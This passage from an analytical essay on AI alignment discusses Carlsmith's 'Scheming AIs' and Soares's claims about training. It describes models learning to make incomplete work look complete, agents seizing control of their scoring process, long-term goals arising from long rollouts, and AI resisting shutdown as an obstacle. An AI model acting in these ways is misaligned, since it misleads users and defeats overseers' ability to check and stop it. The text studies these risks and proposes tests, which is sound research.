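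Researchers could separate ability from motivation by varying how a model expects its work to be checked. They could give the model tasks that it can already do, tell it in half the cases that a program will test the result and in the other half that a person will skim it, and then test all the results with the same program. If the model stopped earlier when it expected a person to skim the result, its skill couldn't explain the difference. This would test whether the model's effort depends on the check it expects, but wouldn't by itself show whether poor grading during training had caused that.

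Under Soares's second claim, a model's effort could rise with its ability and still seem to lag. A model whose graders missed omissions during training may have learned to make its work look complete, and may pursue that goal with great persistence. To the user, it would seem to have stopped trying at the hard part. More ability would then make its reports more convincing without making the work more complete.

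### Goals that outlast the task

Even if rewarding late outcomes trained persistent effort, developers might still have reasons to avoid it, because an agent that learns to pursue distant results could end up with long-term goals of its own. Carlsmith discusses this in his report *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether an AI might behave well in training to gain power later.

Carlsmith argues that longer rollouts create no direct pressure towards goals that extend beyond the rollout, whether it lasts five minutes or a year. If trainers score a delivery agent on its results at month six, they can penalise it for ignoring consequences that arrive by then, but not for ignoring those that arrive in month eight. An agent that gave up some of its month-six score for better results in month eight would do worse in training.

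He still thinks longer rollouts make such goals somewhat more likely. An agent trained on them gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and models them better, so it would need fewer new habits of thought to support a goal that reaches further into the future. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition, which he says he can't justify, that a model trained to care about the next month is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes.

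Even without such goals, an agent has more time in a longer rollout to benefit from a scheme. An agent that wants a high score can't do much about the scoring process in five minutes. Carlsmith argues that if it had a month, it would have a reason to support an attempt to take control of that process, provided the attempt could succeed within the month.

A model rewarded on short-term judgements of long-term value, instead of on the late outcome, might still acquire long-term goals. Carlsmith considers a company that rewards a model for behaviour that seems likely to raise profits over the next year, because year-long rollouts would take too long. The model might learn to aim for good assessments. It might instead learn to care about the profits, as the company presumably hoped, and would then have a goal that extends beyond anything measured in training. Carlsmith leaves open which would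 happen, whereas the participant who proposed hourly ratings expected the model to aim for good assessments.

He adds that judgements may be worse than real outcomes for distinguishing between long-term goals. An evaluator might see that a strategy will probably succeed in three years but miss the harm it will do to other people by then. An engineer rating the delivery agent has a similar difficulty. In an ordinary hour, an agent that wants fewer failures only while the company assigns it to the problem could do the same work as one that would keep wanting fewer failures even if the company ended the project.

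Carlsmith also thinks that in many cases people don't need AIs with long-term goals. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about its reward for the next suggestion could still get them there, as long as they can recognise good suggestions and the AI can't seize control of the reward. A series of short-sighted agents would then serve a long-term aim that none of them held. This is Christiano's point again, but it depends on people recognising good suggestions, which they may not be able to do when the work is hard to check. Carlsmith also notes that such a system might be less competitive than one trained directly on long-term goals, and he expects that people may well train the latter anyway.

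Soares thinks the danger follows from the ability to overcome obstacles, because an attempt to shut the AI down is one more obstacle. A later review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* accepts much of this but describes several ways to avoid the danger, though the reviewer sees plenty of difficulties with each. An AI could want to finish a long task but want more strongly to act with integrity when the two conflict. Its wants could also take a form that doesn't lead it to turn against people in new situations. Or people could keep themselves in the loop and decline to build AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own.

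These are arguments about what training would favour, and Carlsmith offers no experiment measuring how often long rollouts produce such goals. Persistent effort, as defined for the delivery agent, includes stopping when the company tells it to, but the failure rate in month six doesn't measure whether it would stop. To test this, the trainers would have to end some projects early, while the agent still had a promising fix to try, and see whether it handed over its work.
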